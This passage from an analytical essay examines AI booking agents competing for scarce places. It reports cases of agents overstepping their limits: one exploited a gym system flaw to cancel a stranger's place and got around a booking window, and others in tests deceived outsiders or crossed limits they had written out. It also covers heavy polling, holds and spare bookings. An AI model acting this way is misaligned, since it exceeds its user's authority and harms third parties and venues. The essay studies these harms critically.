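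These numbers are very weak evidence of how often a booking agent would harm someone. AISI gave the agents the task of breaking into something, deliberately switched off the developers' filters against hacking, left internet access open, and did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone. It also could not establish when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world. A booking agent also has internet access, and its user may not think to tell it to leave strangers alone, but its task doesn't involve hacking and the developer's filters are normally on. The tests support only the narrower conclusion that an agent can move from its assigned task to deceiving strangers without anyone asking it to.

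### Genie, loose request or bad security

Three competing explanations of the gym case put the fault in different places. Schneier presented the case as a real example of the AI genie, which he had been using as a hypothetical in his talks. A folk-tale genie grants a wish as worded and ignores everything the wisher took for granted. On this view, the fault lies in the agent, which lacked or disregarded limits that any person would have assumed.

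The genie comparison is imperfect because the agent did not grant Bird's wish even literally. Fable 5's reasoning about price-fixing also shows that a model can write out the unspoken limit and then cross it, which a merely literal-minded servant would not do.

Others blame the request, including a Slashdot reader who thought it amounted to asking the agent to bump somebody. Anthropic's airline result partly supports this view, because clearer wording stopped the use of loopholes. TechRepublic also cites a test of AI managers, the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which a plain instruction not to coerce reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested. But users aren't responsible for a harm just because a clearer instruction would have prevented it, since people don't normally have to tell an assistant not to cancel strangers' bookings.

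The remaining explanation is that the gym's software was insecure and anyone curious could have done the same. A person with some technical skill can watch the request her browser sends when she cancels a booking, change the record number and resend it. One commenter on Schneier's blog expected such flaws to multiply as people with no training build their own booking sites, and gave the example of a friend making one for a holiday home. Another compared an agent to a genetic algorithm, a program that keeps changing its attempts and testing the results until something works.

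Bad security explains how the removal was possible, but not why the agent chose it. It also matters how many people would have looked for the flaw themselves. Finding it by hand takes skill and free time, and the person doing it knows whose place she is about to cancel. An agent can do the same search with little effort from a user who has no technical knowledge and never intended to look for a flaw.

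A controlled experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could build a copy of a gym's booking system with invented members and the same missing check, then run agents on it many times with different requests. If agents remove people even when told only to book a place if one opens up, a loosely worded request does not explain the removals. The wording has a large effect if agents remove people only after users ask about moving up the waiting list.

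Giving human assistants the same requests and access would test whether people act as the agent did. If most of them stopped to ask, the request was clear enough for a careful assistant and the agent was at fault. If many found the flaw and used it, bad security and ordinary temptation would explain more of the agent's behavior.

The researchers should then repair the check and count attempts as well as removals. An agent that still asks to cancel a stranger's place shows the same disposition whether or not the server refuses. If the researchers counted only removals, an agent could appear well behaved just because the server blocked its requests. The τ²-bench and Vending-Bench results can't replace this experiment, since neither benchmark gave an agent an ordinary errand in which a stranger could lose a place.

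The useful evidence about the Melbourne case is private. The passage that Schneier quotes gives Bird's question only in indirect speech, so it is unclear whether he asked "is it possible?" or "can you get me to the top?", and that difference bears directly on the dispute. OpenClaw's saved instructions would show whether Bird had earlier told the agent to act without asking. A full record of the agent's requests would show whether it looked for a harmless way to test the flaw before cancelling a real member's place. The supplier's logs would show whether any person had used the same flaw before.

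## How agents crowd others out without breaking in

An agent can take a scarce place from somebody without using a security flaw. It can send requests far more often than other people can, or book places that its user never takes up. Each request may be one the platform would accept from any customer, so a server that checks requests separately would not block them.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that catalogues threats to websites, names three such practices. Scalping means using automation to get scarce goods or services in a way an ordinary customer couldn't by hand. Sniping means making a bid or offer at the last moment, so nobody has time to respond. Denial of inventory means taking stock off sale without completing the purchase. Sniping matters mainly in auctions, but the other two apply to tables and classes. Neither requires reselling, so an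 agent working for a single diner can do both.

### Checking every second

Suppose one place opens in a full class. Twenty people who want it each check the page once a minute, while an agent checks every second. Each person's next check falls at a random point in the coming minute, and the agent's at a random point in the coming second. Whoever notices the place first gets it.

The agent notices after half a second on average. The quickest of the twenty people takes about 2.9 seconds on average. If the agent's check comes *t* seconds after the place opens, the chance that a given person hasn't looked yet is 1 − *t*/60, and the chance that none of the twenty has looked is that number to the power of 20. Averaging over all values of *t* from 0 to 1 gives the agent's chance of winning:

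∫₀¹ (1 − *t*/60)²⁰ d*t* = (60/21) × [1 − (59/60)²¹] ≈ 0.85

The agent wins about 85% of the time, compared with 4.8% if all 21 contenders had an equal chance. Each of the 20 people has about a 0.75% chance, down from 5% without the agent.

The example assumes that everyone is watching when the place opens, that nobody gets an alert, and that the agent can book as quickly as a person once it notices the place. The table shows how the result changes if the agent checks at a different rate or takes longer than the people to send its booking.

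| Agent checks every | Extra time it needs to book | Agent wins | Each person wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | None | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 18 seconds | None | 16% | 4.2% |
| 1 second | None | 85% | 0.75% |
| 0.4 seconds | None | 94% | 0.3% |
| 1 second | 3 seconds | 30% | 3.5% |
| 1 second | 10 seconds | 2% | 4.9% |

With a ten-second handicap, the agent does worse than a person who checks once a minute. Agents can easily be that slow, since they often work through a page one click at a time. In a magazine's 2026 test, an agent took 21 minutes to find a flight. Quicker people or faster programs may have taken the tables that Muse and dots missed at Sun Moon Studio in Oakland, and dots' single success there after many failures is weak evidence of the odds.

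An agent that can write code may avoid the handicap altogether. It can run a short script that checks for a place and sends the booking request as soon as one appears, without filling in a form.

If all 21 contenders used equally fast agents, each would again have a 4.8% chance and none would have an advantage. The platform's server, however, would have to handle 1,260 requests a minute instead of 21.

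The example applies to cancellations, which come at unpredictable times. When a restaurant releases its tables at a known hour, people are already waiting to book, so an agent gains less from checking often and more from sending its booking request quickly.

### Places off sale that nobody is using

A hold protects a customer while she pays, but it also blocks everyone else. The average number of places on hold is the rate at which holds begin multiplied by how long each one lasts. Suppose customers or their agents start 30 ten-minute holds an hour and abandon all of them. Ten minutes is a sixth of an hour, so:

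30 holds per hour × 1/6 hour = 5 places off sale on average

This is a case of Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues. The average number of places held is the same whether the holds come evenly or in bursts, as long as their average rate stays the same, each hold runs its full ten minutes and there are enough places to hold. In a class of 20, a quarter of the places would be unavailable on average, although nobody was buying them.

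Five agents, rather than 30, are enough to do this if each starts a new hold whenever its last one runs out. Each agent then makes six holds an hour and keeps one place off sale continuously.

An agent could crowd out other customers even while being careful with its user's money, by asking for approval before each purchase, as Muse does. If the user is in a meeting when the agent asks, the hold on a place may expire before she answers, and an agent trying not to lose the place might take another hold. A safeguard for the user would then keep other customers from booking that place. This possibility follows from how holds and approvals work, and it may not have happened yet.

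Bookings can tie up places for much longer than holds can. Suppose a user wants to eat out on Saturday but hasn't decided where. Her agent can reserve tables at four restaurants within minutes and cancel three on Friday. People do this too, but they have to make each booking themselves and remember to cancel the spares. By the same formula as for holds, if ten diners a day each make three spare bookings and keep them for two days, 60 tables are unavailable to others at any time. Restaurants lose more when cancellations come late, because a table released an hour before dinner is harder to fill than one released on Thursday.

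Cancelling and rebooking can also keep a place away from other people. An agent might do this to move a booking to another account or to restart a free cancellation period. If it rebooks one second after cancelling, anyone can take the place during that second. But if twenty people are each checking once a minute, there is a 71% chance that none of them checks during that second. A waitlist that offers open places in order would give the place to the next person in line.

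A customer can use multiple accounts to get around limits meant to share places out. In Resy's *What Restaurant Operators Wish You Knew About Reservation Fraud*, Faye Chen, co-founder of the New York venue Double Chicken Please, says bots had used single accounts to hold several reservations in the same week, so the venue stopped allowing that. The obvious way around this rule is to spread the reservations over several accounts, and an agent with access to its user's email could confirm each new account itself.

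But when there are many accounts, each may belong to a different person. If 40 diners each send an agent after the same table, all of them can stay within the limits. Someone refreshing the page by hand would still face about as much competition as from one bot with 40 accounts.

### The blocked account at Resy

In the best-described real case, a venture capital investor asked his agent, Instinct, to get him a table at 4 Charles Prime Rib, a steakhouse in New York's West Village that takes bookings through Resy. Spear Street Technology, a San Francisco startup, makes Instinct, and users send it errands by text message.

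The Israeli news site Ynet reports that the agent sent Resy about 200 requests an hour. Around the times new tables became available, it checked every 0.4 seconds. Resy blocked the investor's account, and he found out only when he tried to book a separate dinner with his parents. The company later restored the account but said it doesn't allow outside bots. Jackson (2026), in *Wait, Are Any of These AI Restaurant Reservation Apps Even Legal?*, puts the ban in August, while Ynet places the events in September.

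An agent making 200 requests an hour checks every 18 seconds. It would win only 16% of the time against twenty people who each check once a minute, but 85% of the time against one such person, and few people watch a booking page all day. The much faster checks at release times probably came from a script, since 0.4 seconds is very little time for a language model to read a page and choose its next step. Writing such a script used to take some skill, which kept most diners from trying it, but the investor only had to send a text message.

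According to Ynet, his account was blocked and he did not get a table. The case therefore shows an agent polling heavily, but not taking a table from another diner. The clearest burden fell on Resy's servers, which at that rate had to answer about 4,800 requests a day for one dinner reservation.

According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, Resy says it restricts outside agents because of security and excessive load, but it allows access through ChatGPT and Claude. Resy announced that diners can enter their details and confirm a reservation inside ChatGPT. So the company accepts AI bookings made through connections it has approved.

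Several reports link Resy's restrictions to Muse. In November 2026, The Guardian reported that sources at Resy described blocking accounts that used bots to seek tables at 4 Charles Prime Rib. The Insider, a Russian news site, relays this directly after noting that Americans had downloaded Muse millions of times. The Ukrainian outlet Channel 24 also describes a flood of automated accounts on Resy immediately after discussing Muse's popularity.

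Muse may well have added to the flood of traffic, but the reports by The Insider and Channel 24 don't establish that it did. The one blocked user whose story is public was using Instinct. If Jackson's date is right, Resy blocked him before Meta announced Muse on 8 September. Neither report identifies a blocked Muse user or gives the number of accounts Resy blocked.

### Diners' assistants and resale bots

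Some of the blocked accounts may have been unrelated to personal assistants, because people were buying and selling reservations at 4 Charles Prime Rib years before these products existed. Columbia News Service's *New York Banned Reservation Resales* (2025) describes Appointment Trader, a marketplace Jonas Frey founded in 2021, where people could sell hard-to-get reservations, including tables at 4 Charles, to the highest bidder.

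A diner who uses an assistant usually wants one table and intends to turn up, so the assistant normally displaces one other party. A reseller doesn't plan to eat at any of the tables she books and has reason to take every one she thinks she can sell, so she can displace dozens of parties in an evening.

It can be hard for a platform to tell whether it is dealing with an agent or a person. Fingerprint's *How to Detect Instinct's AI Agent* explains that Instinct uses a real browser, signs in with its user's password and texts the user for the security code if the site requires one. It doesn't tell the site that it is an agent. Fingerprint sells bot-detection software, so it has an interest in making bots sound hard to spot. Its product labels Instinct a "bad" bot, but the company says this is because Instinct doesn't identify itself, and that most of its users are real customers running errands.

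The categories also overlap. Ynet mentions a service called Spot, which charges $15 to $50 a month to help subscribers get difficult tables. It serves diners, but it can pursue tables for many of them at once. Resellers can use AI as well. The Columbia News Service article reported that Appointment Trader planned to use AI to test New York's ban on reservation resales.

Press accounts often treat all of this as one problem. Barmann (2026), in *AI Is Quickly Driving Restaurant Managers Bonkers, On Multiple Fronts*, moves from the old trouble with bots to the new AI agents in a single sentence. He describes trying to book Julius' Castle, a San Francisco restaurant, at noon on the day it first released its tables. Every slot he chose produced an error, and a month of reservations was gone within about 90 seconds. He found it hard to believe that people had done this unaided.

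He may be right, but people alone could have booked the tables that quickly. If the restaurant released 20 tables a night for 25 nights, a thousand people waiting at noon could have taken all 500 bookings in 90 seconds. Barmann also quotes a customer who had a table in her checkout for a one-night pizza event and lost it within two seconds. Her experience shows that competition was fierce, but not whether she was competing against people or software.

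### No-shows and wrong bookings

Restaurants care more about whether a booked table is used than about who booked it. Resy compared bookings made between April and October 2024 and found that those made by bots and brokers ended in no-shows at four times the rate for its users in general, and were twice as likely to be cancelled within 24 hours of the meal. Resy published only these ratios, in an article that promotes its own security tools.

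The number of tables left empty depends on the ordinary no-show rate. If that rate were, for illustration, 3%, the rate for bots and brokers would be 12%. On average, 0.6 of every 20 tables booked by ordinary diners would stay empty, compared with 2.4 of every 20 booked by bots and brokers.

Angie Rito and Scott Tacinelli, who own Don Angie and San Sabino in New York, told Resy that bots take reservations for resale, and that when nobody buys one, the restaurant finds out only when no guests arrive, often too late to fill the table. They called the effect on a 50-seat restaurant significant. Their managers check the bookings for fakes every day. Guests who struggled to get a reservation may see an empty table beside them and suspect that the restaurant was dishonest about availability.

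These figures describe resale and predate Muse, dots and Instinct. They don't transfer directly to personal assistants, whose users have no unsold tables to abandon. An assistant can cause no-shows in other ways, such as by making spare bookings or getting details wrong. It also makes booking so easy that a user may care less about turning up.

The evidence on assistants is thinner. Barmann, citing Grub Street, reports that Amanda Signorelli, co-owner of New York's Golden Steer, said AI bookings were the most likely to be cancelled and the most likely to contain errors. One such error is booking a table for five when only two people are coming. The three empty seats cost the restaurant as much revenue as a party of three that never arrives.

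Signorelli is in a good position to notice a pattern, but Barmann's article gives no figures to support it. A correct booking made by an agent looks like any other, so restaurants may recognise AI bookings mostly when something has gone wrong, and overestimate how often that happens.

Users sometimes bear the cost instead. Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) mentions a $200 restaurant no-show fee that Instinct ran up for a user, though the site is a weak source. Such a fee compensates the venue if the customer pays it, but Barmann reports that some customers respond to cancellation fees with lawyerly emails, several pages long, that dispute the charge and demand a refund.

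Resy could help settle how reliable assistants' bookings are. Reservations confirmed inside ChatGPT come through a connection Resy has approved, so it should be able to compare their no-show rate with that of bookings made in its own app at the same restaurants. The comparison wouldn't cover agents that hide what they are, but it would be better evidence than individual owners' impressions.

### British restaurants and the telephone

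Muse reached the United Kingdom in late November 2026, and The Guardian reported that week that some restaurateurs preferred to take bookings by telephone. Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026) also reports that British operators had difficulty with automated requests, and that the trouble began around the time of Muse's launch.

Dave Strauss co-owns Bouchon Racine, a London restaurant that had recently been named the best in Britain, and answers its phone himself from 11 each morning. One recent caller sounded human but slightly wrong, so Strauss asked whether it was a bot. It confirmed that it was an AI booking system, and he told it never to call again. Infostart's *Máris kiborították a randalírozó AI-ügynökök az éttermeseket* (2026), a Hungarian retelling, reports that the bot argued with him. The Insider, Channel 24 and the Emirati newspaper Al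 Bayan all report that it didn't argue back, and that Strauss joked that this made the argument unsatisfying.

Jeremy King, who owns Simpson's in the Strand, Arlington and The Park, said his restaurants were becoming more "analogue" and customers would find it easier to get a good table by phoning. Kimberley Coke, whom celebrities pay to get them tables, warned that a flood of AI requests could cause chaos. She said restaurants that take bookings through apps don't know who is coming or whether they will turn up, and that empty tables hurt restaurants especially badly in December. Coke makes her living from personal contacts with restaurants, so she would lose business if an app could do the same job.

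The Insider concludes from these comments that British owners increasingly take bookings by phone to protect themselves from agents, which is more than the interviews support. King describes a change at his own three restaurants. Strauss told The Guardian that he would get rid of online booking if he could, which implies that Bouchon Racine still offers it. None of the retellings gives the number of restaurants that have changed their systems, and agents still make very few bookings overall.

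The telephone slows an agent down, because a program can't check for a table every second if it has to wait for Strauss to pick up each time. He can also ask callers questions they wouldn't face on a web page. But the one bot he described had reached him by phone. If such calls became common, agents could keep a restaurant's line busy while human customers try to get through, and the owner would have to spend time on each call before he knew whether the caller was a bot.

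## Who loses, and when it is unfair

When a class has 20 places and 30 people want one, ten of them go without, whether people or AI agents do the booking. Losing out is unfair only when something is wrong with how the winner got the place.

### What each party loses

Displaced customers seldom know that an agent beat them. In a physical queue, people can see somebody cut in and object, but a booking page shows only that no places are left. Rob Mosher, co-owner of the Chicago restaurant Monteverde, says in the National Restaurant Association's *3rd party reservations unappetizing to restaurants and customers* (2025) that guests who see no availability "assume they're shut out". He was complaining about resale bots, but the page looks the same whoever took the tables. Most displaced customers lose only a chance of a place, whereas the gym member in Melbourne lost a position she already held.

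Venues lose money when a booking goes unused. Amy Zhou, who directs operations for the company behind the Cote steakhouses, said that no-shows normally make up 5% to 10% of a night's bookings but jumped to 25% in 2023, according to Fox Business' *Restaurateur says 'fighting for our lives' against reservation scalping trend*. She blamed bots that booked tables for resale, often with invalid cards, which kept the restaurants from collecting no-show fees. A restaurant that expects 90 of every 100 guests and gets 75 loses a sixth of its sales, which is more than the 5% to 10% profit margin Zhou gave for the industry. The actual loss is somewhat smaller, since the kitchen saves food and walk-ins may fill some tables. Waiters and bartenders lose part of their pay for the evening, and Zhou had to hire people to check bookings every day.

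An agent that books one table for a diner who turns up causes none of these losses. Resy's chief executive, Pablo Rivero, told Fox Business that resale affected less than 2% of the restaurants on the platform, though it hurt them badly.

The platform pays to answer the extra requests and may lose its customers' trust if they think only software gets the good tables. Its countermeasures can also inconvenience honest people. Resy no longer lets users put the same card on several accounts, which stops some bots but could stop a couple who share a card.

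People without agents lose a little each time they compete with one. In the earlier example, a single agent cut each of the other 20 people's chance of getting a cancelled place from 5% to 0.75%. Someone who tried 40 times would get two places on average if the agent weren't competing and 0.3 if it were, but she could never identify a particular class that she would otherwise have got into.

### From filling in a form to taking someone's place

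The clearest wrong an agent can do here is to remove someone from a place she already holds. The platform had told her the place was hers, and she may have kept the time free because of it. A member who deleted her booking by hand would wrong her just as much, so the objection doesn't depend on AI.

An agent that books gym classes beyond the seven-day limit profits from other members' obedience, even though it takes no booking they already hold. Next month's classes are still empty only because those members are waiting until they may book. How serious a breach is depends on what the rule protects. A booking window gives everyone the same starting time, so breaking it harms the people who kept to it. A ban on all outside software is broader, covering both an agent that polls every 0.4 seconds and one that fills in a single form for a blind diner. The blind diner's agent breaks the platform's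 terms, but other diners have little to complain about.

An agent may also win on speed alone, without breaking any posted rule. Some people have always had faster connections and quicker fingers, so a speed advantage isn't unfair in itself, but its size matters. An agent that wins 85% of the time against 20 people leaves each of them almost no chance, and they can't catch up by trying harder. Heavy polling also burdens the server, but a venue that invites agents has accepted that burden, and customers who know about the invitation can decide whether to compete.

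None of these objections applies when the user chooses a class and the agent enters her details about as fast as she would. Someone else may still miss the last place, but that would also have happened if the user had filled in the form herself.

One errand can involve several of these kinds of conduct. Bird asked for ordinary help with morning classes, and by his account the agent found a way past the booking limit and then removed a stranger. A user who agrees to the first step hasn't agreed to the others.

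### A friend who keeps trying

Hardly anyone objects when a person who is at work asks a friend to keep calling a restaurant for a reservation. If asking a friend or paying an assistant is acceptable, it is hard to see why using a program would not be.

The case is stronger still for people who find it harder to compete when bookings are first come, first served, even though the same rule applies to everyone. A nurse working on a ward at noon can't try for tables that a restaurant releases then. A customer who finds typing painful may not finish booking before a hold expires, even if the hold is long enough for everyone else.

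*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about public services, where agents could fill in forms and pursue benefits for people on low incomes, who suffer most from paperwork. In The Indian Express' *Put your AI agents to work with these 5 killer tasks*, the reporter had Muse look for work for his former nanny, who is uncomfortable with technology. It answered eight job advertisements while he loaded groceries into his car, and two families replied within an hour. Jobs are also scarce, so another nanny may have lost out, but few people would call that unfair.

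The comparison with a friend is a better argument for letting an agent book on someone's behalf than for letting it use its speed. A friend gets tired, has other plans and can't check a page every second. An agent that tries to book for the nurse at noon gives her the same chance as people at their desks. If it then checks every second all night, it gives her an advantage over them that her working hours don't justify.

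Scale also matters. Favours between friends stay rare because they take up someone's evening, but no similar limit applies to how many people can use an agent to try to book the same table.

### What a queue is for

The political philosopher Michael Sandel made a well-known case against paying to skip queues in his book *What Money Can't Buy*. *What Money Can't (or Shouldn't) Buy* (2018), a blog's condensed version of his argument, describes companies in Washington that hired people to stand in line for seats at congressional hearings. The companies charged lobbyists $36 to $60 an hour and paid the line-standers, some of them homeless, $10 to $20. When a group of environmentalists arrived for a hearing on climate change, paid line-standers had already taken all the places.

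An agent does a line-stander's job for less than 3 cents an hour if it runs day and night on a $20 monthly subscription. Far more people can afford that, which answers part of the complaint about lobbyists. But the high price of human line-standers also kept their number down.

Defenders of markets say that paid line-standing benefits both sides and gives places to the people who value them most. Jonas Frey, who founded Appointment Trader, told Fox Business that a market price "allocates this scarce resource efficiently". Sandel replies that what people pay depends on what they can afford as well as what they want. He concedes that queues are also biased, because they favour people with free time. Neither prices nor queues reliably give the table to the person who wants it most, so which does better has to be judged case by case.

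Reason's *Markets vs. Morals?* calls Sandel's fondness for queues bizarre. The criticism is partly right about online queues, where 20 people refreshing a page produce nothing useful. An agent that does the refreshing for them helps them.

Effort is useful, however, because people who barely want a table won't bother to refresh a page for it. A price also discourages them, and the money may at least go to the venue. A diner who sends an agent gives up very little time or money, so getting a table shows little about how much she wanted it.

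If a reasonable system gives priority to people who wait, someone who has waited for a table has a fair complaint when another person gets around the system. This is true even though waiting longer doesn't in itself make her deserve the table.

For many goods sold or booked online, first come, first served was never a reasonable rule. *Lotteries, Queues, and Bottlenecks* (2024) distinguishes shortages, in which some people will never get the good, from bottlenecks, in which everyone gets it eventually. A queue suits a bottleneck, such as a dentist's appointment book, because it shares out the waiting fairly. In a shortage, people should have a fair chance of getting the good, which a lottery provides better than a queue. Sun Moon Studio has a shortage, because most people who want one of its 12 seats on a given night will not get one. The agents that tried for its tables made an already unequal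 race more unequal, which is a less serious wrong than spoiling a fair queue.

### Whether the venue's purpose settles the matter

Sandel's answer depends on what the good is for. New York's Public Theater stages free outdoor Shakespeare as a gift to the city, so selling places in line defeats the purpose. In PBS's *What Money Can't Buy and What It Shouldn't Buy*, he doesn't object to paying for better airport parking. The Independent's *What Money Can't Buy* quotes him as seeing "no reason to assume that any single principle" should decide who gets what.

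This test works fairly well for a restaurant or a gym. If a gym limits booking to seven days ahead so that members with unsettled plans can still get a place, an agent that books next month's classes defeats the purpose of the limit, whether or not the server checks the date. Jeremy King wants customers to telephone his London restaurants, and diners who dislike that can eat somewhere else. A venue that is happy to take bookings from agents has no complaint about them.

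But many venues never chose first come, first served for a purpose. It came with their booking software, and the owner may not know whether she minds a program that checks for openings all night, in which case the agent has no intention of hers to respect.

The test also fails when people need what is being sold. Sandel describes Beijing hospitals where scalpers resold appointment tickets costing 14 yuan, about $2, for hundreds of dollars. Some hospitals then opened ticket windows that sold more expensive appointments with shorter lines. The hospitals' approval doesn't make this fair to patients who can't pay. Similarly, if agents crowded people out of medical appointments, a clinic's willingness to accept the agents wouldn't settle whether the result was fair. The venue's purpose can settle most disputes over restaurant tables because a diner who misses one can usually find another.

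### The race between agents

Suppose Maya and Tom both want one cancelled place, which is worth 1 to each of them. Each can check by hand once a minute or use an agent that checks every second. If only Maya has an agent, she wins with probability

∫₀¹ (1 − *t*/60) d*t* = 119/120 ≈ 0.992

and Tom wins with probability 0.008. If both choose the same method, each has a chance of 0.5. Let *d* be the extra cost of using an agent, after subtracting the trouble of checking by hand. The table gives Maya's result first and Tom's second.

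| | Tom checks by hand | Tom uses an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Maya checks by hand | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.008, 0.992 − *d* |
| Maya uses an agent | 0.992 − *d*, 0.008 | 0.5 − *d*, 0.5 − *d* |

An agent raises Maya's chance by about 0.492 whatever Tom does, and the same is true for Tom. If *d* is below 0.492, both use agents, and each ends up with 0.5 − *d*. If *d* is also above zero, they would both have done better if both had checked by hand. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person gains by making one choice whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither made it.

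A free agent may save its user more trouble than it causes. Then *d* is negative, and Maya and Tom both prefer the result with two agents. They face no dilemma, but the platform now gets 120 requests a minute instead of two.

The dilemma returns if the platform passes its costs back to customers. Suppose each agent adds a burden *e* to both customers, through higher prices or more identity checks. Each customer still gains by using an agent if *d* + *e* is below 0.492, but if both use one, both end up worse off when *d* + 2*e* is above zero. With *d* at −0.02 and *e* at 0.03, each gains by using an agent, but both end up 0.04 worse off than if they had both checked by hand.

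When 21 people compete for one place, the first to get an agent gains much more than the last. The first agent raises its user's chance from 1 in 21 (4.8%) to 85%, so if she values the place at $50, the agent is worth about $40 to her on each attempt. Once the other 20 people have agents, someone checking by hand has less than a 0.1% chance. Getting an agent brings her back to 1 in 21, which is worth only about $2.30. Everyone then has the same chance they started with, but the server gets 60 times as many requests.

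Even the 1 in 21 chance holds only if the same people compete. If agents make it so easy to try that 100 more people join, everyone's chance falls to 1 in 121. That may be fair to the newcomers, but it doesn't restore the old odds.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) uses "conflict" for situations like this one, where the parties' interests partly overlap and the outcome could be better for someone without being worse for anyone else. In its restaurant example, an extreme case of spare bookings, an assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town. This can waste more than a polling race, where somebody still gets the place.

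The same report describes GovSim, a test in which AI models share a lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the best models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. In restaurant booking, agents could exhaust a restaurant's willingness to take online bookings at all. That is a closer comparison to the fish in a lake than tables are, because a restaurant has the same number of tables tomorrow however many requests it received today.

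### Whether cheaper agents restore fairness

If agents are unfair because only some people have them, cheaper ones should help, and prices have fallen quickly. OpenAI has extended Dots from its $100 monthly plan to its $20 Plus plan, according to Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*, but has given no date for free accounts. PYMNTS's *Meta’s Muse Can’t Order a Pizza Without Help* reports that Muse's free tier allows up to 100 million tokens a week.

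Paying more has also not reliably brought better results so far. The Indian Express' reporter judged Muse, which is free, better overall than dots, which cost $100 at the time, despite dots' one success at Sun Moon Studio.

Paying users get more attempts and more ways to make them. The daily caps on some of dots' work differ between the Plus and Pro plans. Muse's $20 tier comes with 500 million tokens and its $100 tier with 3 billion, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta’s Muse can now handle your phone call chores for you*. Engadget's *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* (2026) reports that only paying users can have Muse phone a business to make a reservation. That feature could become more valuable if restaurants switch to phone reservations to avoid agents. For now, Muse can call only businesses in the United States, many of which hang up on it.

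If the model used an assumed 10,000 tokens each time it read a booking page, the free allowance of 100 million tokens would cover about one check a minute for a week. Against a rival that checks every second, such an agent would have the same 0.8% chance as Tom checking by hand, but it could keep checking day and night. A script that checks the page without calling the model would use far fewer tokens, so a free user who knew to ask for one could close much of the gap.

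Sharp and colleagues separate three sources of inequality: whether people can get an agent, how good it is and how many they can run. They discuss guaranteeing everyone an adequate agent, even if some people have more powerful ones. This would work well for filling in forms, since one person's better agent takes nothing from anyone else. But when agents compete for one restaurant table, an adequate agent can lose nearly every time to a faster one, so the guarantee would have to cover relative speed.

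*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites early evidence that people with weaker agents lose out when agents negotiate with each other. It also argues that agents could weaken platforms' current power over their users, which is a reason to spread agents widely.

People without agents can do better than the agents. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), AI agents chose between two roads. After a one-sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, groups of 50 GPT agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. In mixed groups of 15 agents and five people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes, compared with 44 minutes for the people.

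Knowing about the competition doesn't necessarily solve this problem. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), the model Haiku picked the same option in every decision, whether or not it knew that nine agents were active. Another model, Sol, spread its requests without a rule requiring it to. Mixing models doesn't guarantee better results either. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) found that a more diverse mix of models made overload worse when resources were scarce.

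These experiments tested crowding, not speed. Applied to restaurants, they suggest that if many copies of one model try to book the same 7 p.m. table, a person without an agent might do well by asking for 6:15 or trying the restaurant next door. She would still have little hope of getting the 7 p.m. table.

Some people will not want an agent, whatever it costs. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) argues that markets run by agents will probably need extra mechanisms for people who don't have an agent or would rather not use one. According to The Week's *Muse*, Muse asks for access to the user's email and calendar and, to work at full capacity, her bank account. Alex Stamos, Meta's former security chief, called giving an agent so much personal data "totally insane". People who refuse an agent for that reason still have to compete with agent users for the same restaurant tables.

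## Limits built into the agent

A developer can restrict what an agent does before any platform has to block it. The safeguards that consumer products advertise mostly protect the user, for example by hiding the user's card number from the model or asking for approval before a purchase. Other people, such as someone waiting for a place in a gym class, need different protection, because they aren't part of the conversation and the action that harms them may not cost the user any money.

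### Written rules about other people

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a document describing how their models should behave, and train the models to follow it. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, dated January 2026, compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but "won’t violate safety codes that protect others". It also holds Claude to a higher standard when Claude acts on its own judgement than when it follows an explicit request. An agent therefore has less excuse for cancelling a stranger's place if its user only asked about moving up than if the user told it to cancel.

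OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells the company's models to prefer approaches that are easy to reverse and "minimally disruptive" to the user and to "non-users". An agent must stay within a scope agreed with its user, even if going further seems to be in the user's interest. OpenAI introduced these rules in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The latest update, in August 2026, mainly covered other subjects, such as conversations with teenagers.

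OpenAI also prohibits hacking unless "applicable instructions" explicitly authorise it, which raises the question of who can authorise it. A company can let a tester attack its own server, but a gym member has no right to authorise an attack on the gym's. OpenAI separately tells its models to obey the law and doesn't let users override that rule. Where the law forbids the access, this probably prevents an agent from hacking on its user's permission alone, provided the agent recognises that this permission isn't enough.

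Neither company has a specific rule against taking a stranger's booking. Anthropic reserves its absolute prohibitions for extreme harms, such as helping to build biological weapons. For lesser harms, Claude is supposed to weigh factors such as how likely and reversible the damage is and whether anyone consented to it. Anthropic argues that judgement handles unforeseen situations better than fixed rules do, but accepts that it is harder to predict and check. A fixed rule seems better for strangers' bookings, because legitimate exceptions are rare and an agent that weighs a stranger's loss against its user's gain may undervalue the loss.

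Judgement is more useful for crowding, where each request is harmless on its own. Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 users sending the same message and choose the response that works best as a policy for all of them. If 1,000 diners' agents each checked a restaurant's page every second, they would burden the server and gain no advantage over one another, even though a single diner's request to do this may seem reasonable.

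Written rules shape what a model tends to do, but they can't stop it from breaking them. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. The tests cover everything in the Model Spec, including tone and personality, so they don't show how often an agent would harm a third party. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution. If Bird's account is right, an agent running on Claude removed a stranger from a waitlist within a few months of the constitution's date.

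### Rewards and tests

Developers can also change what training rewards. They can build a copy of a booking system with invented members, let an agent attempt a task, and compare the database before and after. They can then reward the agent for getting its user a place, unless it did so by cancelling someone else's.

It makes a large difference whether the grader withholds the reward or imposes a penalty. Take the earlier example of a very popular class, in which waiting works 2% of the time and removing a stranger works 30% of the time. Suppose a place earns 1 point, the grader notices a fraction *p* of removals, and any removal it notices earns 0. The average scores are:

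waiting: 0.02

removing a stranger: 0.3 × (1 − *p*)

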